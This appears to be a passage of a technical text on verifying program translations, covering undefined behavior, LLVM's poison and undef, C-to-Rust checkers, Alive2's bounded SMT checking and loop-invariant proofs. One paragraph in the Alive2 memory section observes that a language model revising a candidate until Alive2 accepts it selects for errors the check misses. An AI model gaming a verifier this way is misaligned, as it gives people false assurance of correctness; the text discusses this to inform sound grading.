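Reversing the first change makes the function that returns `true` the reference and the `nsw` version the candidate. At x = 127 the reference returns `true` and the candidate returns poison, so refinement fails. A caller that branches on the result is correct with the reference but has undefined behavior with the candidate. Testing may well miss this, because a compiler is likely to simplify the candidate to `true`, and the test at 127 would then pass.

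Two correct candidates need not be equivalent. In the table, the wrapping version and `true` both refine the `nsw` version, yet they disagree at 127. A compiled build of the reference is itself a refinement of the C source, so a grader that compares candidates with the build may reject a correct candidate that differs from it.

### Correct translations that failed the check

VERT, the C-to-Rust checker from the previous section, uses a build of this kind. It compiles the C program to WebAssembly, a portable low-level format, turns the result into a second Rust program, and requires that program and the translation to produce the same outputs. Kim and colleagues traced 32 of VERT's rejections of correct translations to this requirement. In one kind of case, the C program has undefined behavior on some input and the Rust translation panics there. The C standard allows any result on such an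 input, so the panic is acceptable, but VERT rejects the translation because the compiled copy returns something else.

Kim and colleagues check refinement instead, but their tool, R2C2, still raised 23 false alarms. R2C2 compares the two programs after Clang, LLVM's C compiler, and the Rust compiler have translated them into LLVM IR, because no single formal description covers both C and Rust. If the compilers are correct, the compiled C refines the C source, so a proof that the compiled Rust refines the compiled C also shows that it refines the C source. A counterexample could be a false alarm, because the compiled C may do something definite where the C source had undefined behavior, and a Rust program that does something else there is still a correct translation.

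Twenty of the 23 came from signed overflow. One C function declares a table with

```c
bool subset[n + 1][sum + 1];
```

and its Rust translation builds the same table with

```rust
vec![vec![false; (sum + 1) as usize]; (n + 1) as usize]
```

Let `sum` be `INT_MAX`, which is 2,147,483,647. In the C source `sum + 1` overflows, so the C allows any result. Clang, however, had left the no-overflow mark off this addition, as it is entitled to do, and the compiled programs proceed as follows:

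| Step | Compiled C | Compiled Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to `sum` | Wraps to −2,147,483,648 | Wraps to −2,147,483,648 |
| Widen to 64 bits | Fills the new bits with zeros: 2,147,483,648 | Copies the sign bit: 18,446,744,071,562,067,968 as an unsigned number |
| Create the table | Allocates rows of that length | Panics, because the length exceeds what a `Vec` can hold |

Before R2C2 reports a counterexample, it runs the reference's compiled C code in an interpreter that detects undefined behavior, and it discards the counterexample if the interpreter finds any. Here the compiled code no longer contained undefined behavior. The remaining three false alarms came from reads beyond the end of a row in a two-dimensional array. C forbids such a read even when it lands inside the array as a whole, but the compiled code just computes an address and reads from it.

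VERT accepted 5 of these 23 translations, and so did RustAssure, a checker that uses symbolic execution. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the two tools covering few inputs. Neither tries extreme values such as `INT_MAX`, so neither reached the inputs that triggered R2C2's false alarms. The false alarms therefore result partly from R2C2's more thorough search. Rerunning each counterexample on the original C, compiled with signed-overflow detection, should remove the 20 overflow cases without anyone reading the code.

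### Where every candidate passes

The rule that keeps correct candidates from being rejected can also let wrong ones pass. If the reference has undefined behavior on an input, a candidate may do anything there, and if it has undefined behavior on every input, every candidate passes. According to *Please don't use undef in tests (part 2)*, a post on the LLVM developers' forum, about a third of the tests in LLVM's own test suite trigger undefined behavior. Alive2 cannot establish whether the optimizations in those tests are correct. Many of the programs branch on undef, which is undefined behavior, so any output would refine them.

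Proofs have the same gap. Kim and colleagues give the example of a C function that copies its input into an array on the stack, the area of memory that holds a function's local variables. An input too large for the stack gives the C program undefined behavior, so the theorem places no constraint on the Rust program for that input, even though it covers every input.

Memory allocation shows how much a loose reading of the reference can excuse. Many C programmers use the result of `malloc` without checking whether it is null:

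```c
int *p = malloc(4);
*p = 0;
```

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, asked what a checker should assume about such code. If `malloc` may return null at any time, one of the allowed runs of this program writes through a null pointer. That is undefined behavior, so the program's set of behaviors includes every possible behavior. A compiler could replace both lines with `exit()` and the check would pass. This replacement would be absurd, since it would break every program written in this style.

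Assuming that `malloc` always succeeds rules out the `exit()` replacement, because the only allowed run writes 0 and continues. But it permits a different bad change, in which the compiler treats the `if (p)` test that other programmers write before using the pointer as useless and deletes it. Lee and colleagues also considered letting `malloc` fail exactly when memory runs out. That assumption fits the machine best, but the checker would then reject the removal of unused allocations, an optimization that LLVM performs and its developers want to keep.

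They solve this by running the check under both of the first two assumptions and accepting an optimization only if it passes each time, because the check under each assumption rejects the bad change that it would accept under the other.

A grader of translations can use the same idea. If the C function never checks whether its allocations succeeded, a checker that lets allocation fail will accept any Rust translation of the code after the first unchecked use. A second check in which allocation always succeeds restores a real comparison. Signed overflow is simpler to handle, because the `-fwrapv` option in GCC and Clang makes overflow wrap, which gives the reference a definite result to compare. But the grader must then reject a translation that panics on overflow, even though many code owners would prefer the panic.

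### The tester's version

A tester who only runs programs cannot see undefined behavior directly, because the C program can print a number with no sign that it resulted from undefined behavior. Instead of checking refinement, the tester discards any difference on an input where the C program may have had undefined behavior, but those inputs are hard to find.

Hassnain uses the rule from the previous section, and each part of it detects something different. Its error detectors are two *sanitizers*, checks that a compiler builds into a program to report faults as they happen. AddressSanitizer reports invalid memory accesses, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports faults such as signed overflow. Hassnain also has them report conversions of floating-point numbers to integer types too small to hold them.

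Comparing the optimization levels `-O0`, `-O1` and `-O2` can reveal reads of uninitialized variables, because the leftover value in memory often changes with the level. AddressSanitizer does not detect these reads.

Each compiler must document whether `char` is signed, so a difference there does not involve undefined behavior. Hassnain treats GCC's and Clang's behavior as part of the reference for other choices of this kind, such as a 64-bit `long` on Linux. The re-test does not count differences in values that the standard leaves open altogether. For instance, one translated library had replaced C's `rand()`, and the standard does not fix the sequence of numbers that `rand()` returns.

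If a check crashes or times out on an input, that input does not count either, which favors the candidate in doubtful cases. Undefined behavior and broken preconditions together excluded only 12 of 180 candidate defects. Most of the faults in these translations occurred on inputs where the C program was well defined.

The rule can miss undefined behavior, and it can also exclude too much. In one program the C read stale data from the stack and the sanitizers missed it, so Hassnain excluded the case by hand. The rule excluded too much for `uniq`, the command that drops repeated lines. The Rust version came from C2SaferRust, a translator that has a language model rewrite Rust produced by a rule-based tool, and it crashed with a segmentation fault. The crash did not count because the C program adds zero to a null pointer on every input it reads, which is undefined behavior in the 2017 C standard.

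That verdict is correct by the definition of refinement, but it is useless to anyone who wants a working `uniq`. Adding zero to a null pointer does no harm in practice, and the owner of the C program would certainly count the crash as a bug. Here it makes sense to repair the reference first by avoiding one unnecessary addition.

### Removing undef from LLVM

Part of the difficulty will go away if LLVM's developers succeed in removing undef. Its value can change at each use, so ordinary reasoning about programs fails, and the forum post quoted above attributes many wrong optimizations to it. `freeze` was one step towards replacing it. By December 2025, LLVM automatically warned about proposed changes that add new uses, in a message describing undef as "now deprecated" (LLVM, 2025). A developer later reported in *Please don't use undef in tests (part 2)* that the warnings had reduced new uses.

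*Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) shows that two constructs can replace all the remaining, harder uses of undef, with minimal effect on how fast programs compile or run. The paper describes replacing these uses as the last obstacle to dropping undef altogether.

LLVM has not yet dropped undef. The commit message *Add support for undef values* notes that it is still common in the code that passes between the compiler's stages. The tool this commit changes treats each undef as `freeze poison`, an arbitrary value that the tool picks again each time an instruction uses it. This is a legitimate refinement because it selects one of the behaviors that undef allows, but the message acknowledges that this treatment still fails to reproduce some compiler bugs.

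Kim and colleagues left undef out of their description of LLVM IR, so they first had to remove it from the compiled programs. They replaced it with poison in the C and with zero or null in the Rust. Both replacements make it easier for the candidate to pass, because poison in the reference allows more results and a fixed value in the candidate produces fewer. They argue that this is safe in most cases if the translation uses only safe Rust, which never reads a value before setting it. They then reviewed the compiled code by hand and found undef in 62 Rust programs, none of which read it, and in 14 C programs. Nine of the C programs never read it either, and in the other five it stood for an uninitialized variable, which C already forbids a program to read.

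## Bounded checking with a solver, as Alive2 does it

Alive2 automatically checks refinement between two functions in LLVM IR, without hints about how one became the other. The reference is usually a function before one of LLVM's optimizations, and the candidate is the same function afterwards. The check works the same way when a person or a language model wrote the candidate.

### From two functions to a verdict

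The procedure that Lopes and colleagues describe comes to five steps:

1. Alive2 reads both functions into its own representation. It borrows LLVM's parser but does its own analysis of the code, since LLVM is the program under test.
2. It removes the loops by copying each loop's body a fixed number of times, the *unroll factor*. A run that needs another pass jumps to an artificial dead end, and Alive2 excludes every such run from the comparison.
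3. It translates each function into formulas. Every variable becomes a pair, with one expression for its value and another for whether it is poison. Where two branches rejoin, an if-then-else expression merges them, so a single formula covers all paths. The formulas for the end of the function give its return value, the contents of memory, and whether undefined behavior has occurred.
4. It runs the SMT solver Z3 to search for an input on which the candidate's final state does not refine the reference's.
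5. It reports the outcome. If the solver finds such an input, Alive2 prints it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, Alive2 prints "Transformation seems to be correct!" Otherwise there is no answer, because the solver ran out of time or memory or because a function uses a part of LLVM that Alive2 does not model.

In the fourth step, Alive2 runs several small searches, which are easier for the solver than one large search and show what kind of fault the candidate has. Alive2 checks whether the candidate can have undefined behavior where the reference has none, whether it can return poison where the reference returns an ordinary value, whether the ordinary return values can differ, and whether memory can differ. Before these searches, Alive2 checks that at least one input meets the preconditions, because without such an input the searches would have nothing to compare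 and would find no fault.

LLVM has 258 general-purpose built-in operations, and in 2021 Alive2 modeled 54 of them. It treats any other as a call to an unknown function that may change all of memory and return anything. If a counterexample depends on what that function did, Alive2 withholds it and lists the unsupported features, because Lopes and colleagues aimed for no false alarms.

### Doubling and halving a byte

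Suppose an optimizer simplifies `(x * 2) / 2` to `x`. For unsigned 8-bit numbers, the two functions are:

```llvm
define i8 @reference(i8 %x) {
  %m = mul i8 %x, 2
  %r = udiv i8 %m, 2
  ret i8 %r
}

define i8 @candidate(i8 %x) {
  ret i8 %x
}
```

The functions have no loops and do not touch memory. The multiplication wraps on overflow, so it never produces poison, and dividing by the constant 2 is always defined. For an ordinary argument, only the return values remain to compare, and the solver searches for an x from 0 to 255 with

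((2x) mod 256) div 2 ≠ x

where div drops the remainder. One solution is x = 200. Doubling it gives 400, which wraps to 144, and half of that is 72, while the candidate returns 200. Every x from 128 up fails in the same way, because doubling loses the top bit and the reference returns x − 128. Alive2 needs only one of these values to reject the change.

Now write `mul nuw` in place of `mul`. The mark, "no unsigned wrap", is the unsigned counterpart of `nsw`. An overflow now gives poison, so the return values have to match only where the product fits, and the search becomes

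2x ≤ 255 and ((2x) mod 256) div 2 ≠ x

The first condition limits x to 127 or less. In that range the product never wraps, and halving it gives x back. The search has no solution, so the change is valid.

The `nsw` mark usually comes from the source language. In C, `unsigned int` arithmetic wraps, so a compiler must keep both operations. For a signed `int`, the compiler adds the mark and may return `x` directly.

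A program could check an 8-bit argument by trying all 256 values, but two 64-bit arguments have 2¹²⁸ combinations, which is too many to try. The solver instead turns each bit into a true-or-false variable and each arithmetic operation into a logic circuit, then reasons about the circuit. Additions and shifts give small circuits. Multiplying or dividing two variables gives large ones, and the solver may then fail to prove even an obvious fact. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Alive2 the claim that (x / y) · y ≤ x for unsigned 32-bit numbers, and it had not finished after two hours.

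### Matching one choice with another

Each function above has one result per input, but some LLVM IR instructions allow several. For example, `freeze poison` yields an arbitrary number. Suppose the reference takes such a number and keeps its lowest two bits, so it may return 0, 1, 2 or 3. The candidate keeps only the lowest bit, so it may return 0 or 1. The candidate is correct because the reference allows both of these results.

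To state this in general, write N for the choices the reference makes, N′ for those the candidate makes, and a ⊒ b for "b refines a". Leaving out preconditions, the claim is

∀x, ∀N′, ∃N : f(x, N) ⊒ f′(x, N′)

For every input and every choice the candidate makes, the reference must have some choice with a matching result. Alive2 gives the solver the opposite claim, and a solution to it is a counterexample:

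∃x, ∃N′, ∀N : not (f(x, N) ⊒ f′(x, N′))

To find a counterexample, the solver must pick an input and choices for the candidate that no choice by the reference can match. The order of the quantifiers matters. If the solver could also pick the reference's choice, it could pick 2 for the reference and 1 for the candidate, and Alive2 would reject a correct program. If the two functions are swapped, the reference can return only 0 or 1, so the candidate returning 2 is a genuine counterexample.

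The "for all" inside the search makes it much harder. Lopes and colleagues found a few pairs of functions on which Z3 could not reach an answer because it handles such formulas incompletely. To limit the number of choices, Alive2 treats an argument as either wholly undef or not undef, although LLVM lets single bits be undef. Without this restriction, a 32-bit argument would have about 2 to the power of 2³² possible values. As a result, Alive2 can miss a fault that occurs only when an argument is partly undef.

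### Memory

Pointers add another difficulty, because a write through one pointer may change what the program later reads through another. Lee and colleagues, who designed Alive2's treatment of memory, explain it with a function much like this one:

```c
int f(int *arg) {
  int *own = malloc(sizeof(int));
  *own = 10;
  int *other = g(arg);
  *other = 20;
  return *own;
}
```

LLVM deletes `own` and makes `f` return 10 directly. This is correct only if neither `g` nor the write through `other` can reach the memory that `own` points to. LLVM's rules guarantee this because `f` never passes `own` to other code.

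Alive2 numbers each separately allocated piece of memory, or *block*, and represents a pointer as a block number and an offset within that block. An access beyond the block's size is undefined behavior. Without loops, a function can touch only a limited number of blocks, so a few bits are enough to number them. The first bit is 1 for blocks that the function itself allocates and 0 for all others, which rules out many overlaps from the start. In the example, `own` points to block 100 and `arg` to block 000, while 011 stands for the rest of memory. The pointer `other` may refer to block 000 or 001.

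Each block has its own array of bytes in the formulas, so the write through `other` can change only the arrays for 000 and 001, and the array for 100 still holds 10 when the function returns. With a single array for all of memory, the solver would have had to work this out. Separate arrays save the solver a lot of work in ordinary code. Lee and colleagues measured five real programs and found that over 96% of the pointers used to read or write could refer only to the function's own blocks or only to outside ones, and half could refer to just one block.

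The encoding leaves out some behavior to save time. It places a function's own blocks in one half of the address space and all other blocks in the second half, so it doesn't cover every possible ordering of blocks. It models library functions such as `strlen` and `memcmp` only up to a fixed length. It also ignores global variables whose initial values are partly undef.

Lee and colleagues consider these omissions harmless in practice because a compiler has limited analysis abilities and is not malicious, though they add that the second assumption may fail in some contexts. One such context is a search process or a language model that keeps revising its candidate until Alive2 accepts it. Even without any intent to deceive, this process selects for errors that the check misses. A grader using Alive2 this way should also run the accepted candidate on ordinary tests.

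### One function at a time

Alive2 compares two functions at a time. When one of them calls another function, Alive2 assumes only that matching arguments and memory lead to matching results, without analyzing the callee's body, much as Strichman and Godlin's regression verification does for unchanged functions. If every function in a program passes under this assumption, the whole program is correct.

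The assumption excludes changes that depend on more than one function. Suppose `g` always returns 5 and the compiler replaces a call to `g` inside `f` with the number 5. The program behaves as before, but the change would fail Alive2's check because the new `f` does not refine the old one for every possible `g`. Similarly, if a developer refactors by moving three lines into a helper function, the candidate makes a call that the reference never made, and Alive2 allows no new calls. The grader has to paste the helper's body back into the candidate before running the check.

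Alive2 models some library functions. For example, LLVM replaces `printf` of a constant string with the simpler `puts`, and without models of both functions the change would look like a fault.

### What a pass means

The following C functions differ only after 100 passes of their loops:

```c
unsigned reference(unsigned n) {
  unsigned i = 0;
  while (i < n) i++;
  return i;
}

unsigned candidate(unsigned n) {
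  unsigned i = 0;
  while (i < n && i < 100) i++;
  return i;
}
```

The reference returns n, and the candidate returns the smaller of n and 100. Suppose the check covers runs of up to eight passes. For n from 0 to 8, both functions finish within that limit and return the same number. For any larger n, both runs hit the dead end and Alive2 leaves them out. Alive2 therefore accepts the candidate after checking only nine inputs, although the candidate gives a wrong answer for every n above 100, which is 4,294,967,195 of the 4,294,967,296 possible inputs.

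A pass from Alive2 therefore means that the candidate refines the reference, at the integer widths written in the code, on every input for which both functions finish within the unroll factor. This assumes that any functions they call behave alike and that no fault falls into the cases the encoding omits. If neither function has loops, the pass covers all inputs under the same assumptions.

Raising the unroll factor makes a passing result stronger but harder to get. Lopes and colleagues recommend a factor of at least 2 even for changes that don't alter the loop, so that the check includes at least one return to the top of the loop. Some optimizations combine 32 iterations of the old loop into one iteration of the new one, so covering two iterations of the new loop takes a factor of 64. When the team raised the factor on LLVM's own tests, fewer passed because more checks ran out of time or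 memory.

Alive2 checks one integer width at a time because it needs a definite number of bits to build its circuits. A successful check on 32-bit integers does not carry over to 64-bit ones, so the user has to repeat it for each width.

A pass also depends on the solver being correct. While developing Alive2, the team found six bugs that could make Z3 give wrong answers, along with six crashes. Since Z3 decides when no counterexample can be found, a wrong answer could let a faulty candidate pass. A counterexample is safer to trust because anyone can check it by running both programs on it.

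### The 2021 record

Lopes and colleagues first ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, which contains about 36,000 functions for testing optimizations on LLVM IR. These tests almost always pass, but bugs can remain because each test only compares the optimizer's output with text that a developer stored earlier, and that text can itself be a wrong translation.

Alive2 reported 121 refinement failures in these tests. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that fail by design when an outside tool runs them, so Alive2 came close to its goal of no false alarms but did not quite meet it. The largest group, 43, involved undef. The team reported 47 bugs that LLVM's developers did not already know about, and 28 of them had fixes by the time the paper appeared in June 2021. The work also led to eight patches to LLVM's language reference. The team wrote five of these and advised on the other three.

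In one of the bugs, the reference adds four signed 8-bit numbers in order, a + b + c + d, with every addition marked no-overflow. The optimizer rearranged this to (a + c) + (b + d), so that the processor could do two additions at once, and kept the marks. If a = 100, b = −100, c = 100 and d = −100, the original running totals are 0, 100 and 0, which all fit in 8 bits. The new version starts with 100 + 100 = 200, which overflows and produces poison. The fix was to drop the marks from the new version.

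To find out how many bugs Alive2 misses, its team tested it on 36 chosen at random from publicly reported LLVM bugs that other people had found, and it caught 29. Of the seven it missed, one appeared only after about 2¹⁶ loop iterations, and another involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 does not support. The other five required a called function to change one of the caller's local variables, which Alive2's memory model did not allow for at the time. A detection rate of about 80% is high for a fully automatic tool, but it applies to known compiler bugs, and code rewritten by a language model may have other kinds of faults.

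Alive2 could decide whether an optimization was correct much less often on whole applications. When the team compiled the database SQLite, the optimizer changed about 12,200 functions, counting each optimization pass separately. Alive2 proved 2,314 of these changes correct and 38 incorrect. It could not decide the rest, about four fifths, mostly because the functions used features it did not support.

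### Current use and processor back ends

LLVM's developers now use Alive2 routinely, often through a public website where anyone can paste in two functions. Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025), in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, counted more than 900 issues in LLVM's bug tracker that link to it. Researchers also use it to grade optimizations written by language models. To make checking faster, the tool DESTIVA marks the instructions that an optimization changes and has Alive2 check only that fragment, according to Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*.

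Alive2 remains weak on loops, widths and hard arithmetic. Liao and colleagues ran it on 30 correct changes to loop-free functions, each at a fixed width, and it proved 20 within two hours. They chose 15 of the 30 because Alive2 could not settle them in ten seconds, so the result reflects hard cases rather than typical ones. On 30 incorrect changes, Alive2 found a counterexample for 29, half of them in about a tenth of a second or less.

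The largest extension takes Alive2 beyond LLVM IR. A compiler's *back end* translates the IR into assembly code for a particular processor, and LLVM's back ends contain about a million lines of C++. *Automated Translation Validation for an LLVM Backend* (Boushehrinejad Moradi, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presented a prototype for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones. Berger and colleagues describe the finished tool, arm-tv.

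Alive2 cannot read assembly, so arm-tv first compiles a function with LLVM's back end and then *lifts* the assembly, or translates it back into LLVM IR. LLVM's optimizer simplifies the lifted code, and Alive2 checks that the result refines the original function. Before simplification, the lifted code for even a trivial function runs to hundreds of instructions because it imitates the processor's registers and stack. A bug in the optimizer can also cause a failed check, which has happened a few times.

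Lifting must not introduce undefined behavior that the processor lacks. Dividing by zero is undefined in LLVM IR, but the ARM instruction returns 0. Translating the instruction directly into an LLVM division would make correct assembly look faulty, so arm-tv adds a test for a zero divisor. It also puts an arbitrary value in any register whose contents the rules for ARM programs do not fix at the start of a function, so that a function relying on a leftover value fails the check.

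Memory took more work because a pointer in assembly is just a number and can reach any address, which the pairing of block and offset does not allow. The team gave Alive2 a separate mode for lifted code in which pointers behave this way. At first the mode was so slow that it could not handle some functions with two memory operations. Copying facts from the original function to the lifted one, such as which pointers must be valid, made it practical. With a ten-minute limit, 3.1% of the checks on LLVM's test functions timed out, compared with 40% on functions from a standard set of benchmark programs.

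arm-tv found 45 new bugs in the ARM back end, and most now have fixes. One concerned code that loads 16 bytes from memory, replaces the byte at position i, and stores all 16 back. The back end turned this into a single write to the i-th byte after the start. For i from 0 to 15 the results agree. For a larger i, the IR puts poison in the 16 bytes but touches nothing else, whereas the assembly overwrote unrelated memory. If i came from a program's user, an attacker might have been able to exploit the write. The corrected code keeps only the lowest four bits of i, so the write stays within the 16 bytes. Ordinary tests would probably have missed this bug, since they seldom use an invalid position and the damage appears somewhere else.

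In *Translation validation for LLVM's RISC-V Backend*, Briles and Regehr (2025) applied the same steps to RISC-V, an open processor design. They show a bug in how LLVM compiled a function that counts the zero bits at the low end of a number and returns 0 if the number is 0. For 8-bit numbers, the compiled code sets an extra bit just above the number, counts the low zeros, and takes the bitwise AND of the count and 7. An input of 0 gives a count of 8, which the AND turns into 0, and every other count stays the same. For 7-bit numbers, the compiled code used 6 instead of 7. Since 6 is 110 in binary, the AND cleared the lowest bit of every count, so an input of 2 gave 0 instead of 1.

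They found only one new bug specific to RISC-V, along with some unfixed bugs that arm-tv had already found. They explain that the back ends share much of their code, and that arm-tv had probably caught most of the easier bugs in that shared code.

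## Proving equivalence for every input

Alive2 accepted the wrong loop in the previous section because it checked only runs of up to eight passes. A larger unroll factor only raises that limit, but a proof about an arbitrary pass removes it. The prover finds a fact that links the two programs at the start of a pass and shows that it still holds at the start of the next. If the fact also holds before the first pass, it holds after any number of passes.

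### Simulation relations and loop invariants

A *loop invariant* is a statement that is true every time a program reaches the top of a loop. In *SkillForge*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write invariants for Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and list the conditions an invariant must meet. It must hold when the loop starts, each pass must preserve it, and together with the loop's exit condition it must imply the result being proved. The first two conditions are the base case and the inductive step of an induction on the number of passes.

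With two programs, the invariant has to describe both at once. A *simulation relation* is a list of pairs of matching points, one point in each program. Each pair comes with the facts that link the two programs' variables and memory at those points. This pair of loops is a simplified version of an example from Necula, with unsigned variables throughout:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = g * i + 3;       /* reference */

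v = 3;                                          /* candidate */
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { a[i] = v; v += g; }
```

The candidate does an addition in each pass where the reference does a multiplication. The simulation relation has three rows:

| Matching points | Facts that link the programs |
|---|---|
| Both at the start | Same n and same memory |
| Both at the loop test | Same i, n and memory, and v = g·i + 3 |
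| Both at the end | Same memory |

A checker takes the rows in order. Both programs first reach the loop test with i = 0, where v = 3 = g·0 + 3. At the loop test, i and n are the same in both programs, so either both loops continue or both stop. If they continue, they write the same number to `a[i]`, and v becomes g·i + 3 + g = g·(i + 1) + 3, so the second row holds for the next i. If they stop, memory is the same in both, so the third row holds. No step contains a whole loop, so a solver can check each one without a bound on the number of iterations.

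One step is valid only if the write to `a[i]` leaves `g` unchanged. GCC and Necula's checker both assume this because `a` and `g` are separate global variables. Necula notes that the assumption could fail, since the code doesn't check `i` against the length of the array. But a write past the end of the array is undefined behavior in C, so a proof of refinement may ignore that case.

The facts must also be strong enough to prove that the outputs match. *Verifying Equivalence of Database-Driven Applications* (2017) gives an extreme example of a fact that is too weak, the invariant "true". It holds at the start and every step preserves it, but it proves nothing about the outputs.

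### The sum from 1 to n

Here is the sum from the first section again, now in C:

```c
unsigned total(unsigned n) {
  unsigned i = 0, s = 0;
  while (i < n) { i++; s += i; }
  return s;
}

unsigned total_fast(unsigned n) {
  return n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

Suppose first that the variables hold non-negative integers of any size. The candidate has no loop, so it stays just before its `return` while the reference runs. The invariant at the reference's loop test is

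i ≤ n and s = i(i + 1)/2

The proof has four steps:

1. At the start, i and s are both 0. Since 0 ≤ n and 0·1/2 = 0, the invariant holds.
2. A pass runs only if i < n, so the new value i + 1 is still at most n. The new sum is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the formula for i + 1.
3. The loop stops when i ≥ n. Since the invariant gives i ≤ n, i equals n, and s is n(n + 1)/2, the value the candidate returns.
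4. The loop does stop, because n − i falls by one in each pass. Without this step, the reference might run forever on an input for which the candidate returns an answer.

The condition i ≤ n is easy to forget. Without it, the third step would prove only that s is the sum up to some number greater than or equal to n.

On most machines, however, an `unsigned` variable in C has 32 bits, and its arithmetic wraps at 2³² = 4,294,967,296. The second step of the proof then fails at i = 65,535. The sum so far is 2,147,450,880, which matches the formula. The next pass adds 65,536 to give 2,147,516,416, which still fits in 32 bits. But the candidate computes 65,536 × 65,537 = 4,295,032,832 before it divides. That product wraps to 65,536, and half of it is 32,768.

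| n | `total` | `total_fast` |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 36 |
| 65,535 | 2,147,450,880 | 2,147,450,880 |
| 65,536 | 2,147,516,416 | 32,768 |
| 92,681 | 4,294,930,221 | 2,147,446,573 |
| 92,682 | 55,607 | 55,607 |

In the last row, the reference's own sum wraps, and the two programs happen to agree again. Neither result is the true sum, but equivalence requires only that the program match the reference.

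The candidate passes a check limited to eight iterations, which covers n = 0 to 8. The check would have to unroll the loop 65,536 times to reach the first failure. Random testing would do better, because the programs disagree on exactly half of all 32-bit inputs.

Rewriting the invariant without the division, as 2s = i(i + 1) with both sides wrapped at 2³², gives one that is inductive but, like "true", too weak to show that the results match. It holds at the start, and every pass preserves it. But doubling a 32-bit number discards its top bit, so at i = 65,536 the equation allows s to be either 2,147,516,416 or 32,768.

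A developer might instead fix the candidate by multiplying in 64 bits:

```c
return (uint64_t)n * (n + 1) / 2;
```

This version is wrong on one input out of 4,294,967,296. It still computes `n + 1` in 32 bits, so for n = 4,294,967,295 the addition wraps to 0 and the function returns 0, while the loop returns 2,147,483,648. Random testing would almost certainly miss this, but testing the largest value would catch it. A proof attempt fails at the last step, where the prover has to show that `n + 1` doesn't wrap. Writing `((uint64_t)n + 1)` fixes the error, and the proof then succeeds for all inputs with the invariant that s is the last 32 bits of the true sum.

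### Loops that never end

A server may read requests and send replies until someone switches it off. Its loop has no final state to compare, so two such servers are equivalent if they always send the same replies to the same requests. This is usually proved by *coinduction*. The prover assumes that the two loops behave alike from the top, follows each through one pass, and checks that they produced the same output. If both return to the top and the invariant relating their states still holds, the prover may use the assumption for all later passes.

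The prover may use the assumption only after both programs have made progress, since using it at once would be circular. If the two servers ever sent different replies, there would be a first pass in which the replies differed, and the check on a single pass rules that out.

Kim and colleagues use coinduction to relate loops in C and Rust. In their main example, each program copies an array, sorts the copy and looks for two equal neighbors. The C loop has an index i and compares elements i − 1 and i, while the Rust loop slides a two-element window along the list. The invariant is that both programs hold the same sorted list and that the window starts at i − 1. Each pass therefore compares the same two numbers in both programs, and either both loops exit with the same answer or both move on by one. These loops always end, but coinduction also applies to loops that do not.

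### Finding the relation

Checking a simulation relation is routine, but Dahiya and Bansal point out in *Black-box equivalence checking across compiler optimizations* that finding one is undecidable in general. Every tool therefore guesses the relation, and the kinds of programs it can handle depend on how it guesses.

Each GCC pass alters the program in a limited way, so Necula's tool can match the branches of the two versions using simple heuristics. It then tries to prove the equations that link their variables, using rules of algebra like those the compiler uses. A change outside those rules causes a false alarm. According to Dahiya and Bansal, replacing a simple `if` block with one conditional instruction is enough to make the tool fail.

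Dahiya and Bansal's tool takes only the unoptimized and fully optimized machine code as input. For each path between the entry, exit and loop tops of the optimized program, it looks for a path in the unoptimized one that runs under the same conditions. It generates possible relations between the two programs' variables, keeps those it can prove, and backtracks to try another path if it gets stuck. It proved equivalence for about 74% of the functions in C programs from the SPEC benchmark suite, compiled with four compilers.

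Part of that success came from modeling undefined behavior, which raised the success rates by 15% to 52%. One of the paper's examples adds the positive elements of a 144-element global array to a global variable, `sum`. The optimized code keeps the running total in a register and writes it to `sum` once, after the loop. This is correct only if the pointer into the array never points at `sum`. The tool can assume this because reading beyond the array would be undefined behavior. The invariant is then that the two programs' memory matches everywhere except at `sum`, and that the register holds the value `sum` has in the unoptimized program.

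*Regression verification*, the method of Strichman and Godlin, avoids the search by assuming the most obvious relation. It turns every loop into a recursive function and then treats the recursive calls as it treats calls to unchanged functions, replacing them in both versions with one stand-in U that gives equal results for equal arguments. Veitsman (2016), in *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification*, illustrates this with two functions for the greatest common divisor of non-negative integers. In shortened form they are:

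```c
int gcd1(int a, int b) { if (!b) return a;  return gcd1(b, a % b); }
int gcd2(int x, int y) { if (y > 0) return gcd2(y, x % y);  return x; }
```

After the replacement, both functions return their first argument if the second is 0, and otherwise return U of the same two arguments. Neither contains a loop or recursion, so CBMC can compare them completely. This step is in effect an induction, because it assumes that the inner calls agree and proves that the outer calls do.

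The result is partial equivalence, which covers only inputs on which both functions return. A function that never returns counts as equivalent to any other function, so a grader must show separately that the candidate stops. The original tool has methods for proving that two functions stop on the same inputs.

The method needs the two functions to make matching recursive calls. Veitsman shows it failing on two correct ways of summing from 1 to n. One adds n and calls itself on n − 1, and the other adds n and n − 1 and calls itself on n − 2. For n = 3, the solver has to compare 3 + U(2) with 3 + 2 + U(1), and it has no constraint on U that makes them equal. Veitsman fixes this by expanding the slower function once, so that both calls are on n − 2, and separately checking the small inputs on which one function stops before the other. The method can't handle the closed formula from the worked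 example, which contains no call to match U(n − 1).

Another source of guesses is the behavior of the programs as they run. Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues (2013), in *Data-driven equivalence checking*, record the values of variables during test runs, look for equations that fit them, and give those equations to a solver to check. For the summing loop, a run with n = 4 records these values at the loop test:

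| i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The equation 2s = i² + i fits all five columns. The test runs are used only to guess the equation, so having too few can make the proof fail but cannot make a wrong proof succeed. In 32-bit arithmetic, the solver would reject s = i(i + 1)/2 no matter how many runs with small inputs fit it.

*Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking*, by Churchill, Padon and colleagues, also uses recorded runs, but to decide which points in the two programs to match. It lines up the programs' states over a set of runs and builds a *product program*, a single program that performs the matched stretches of both together. An ordinary invariant of the product program is then a relation between the states of the two original programs.

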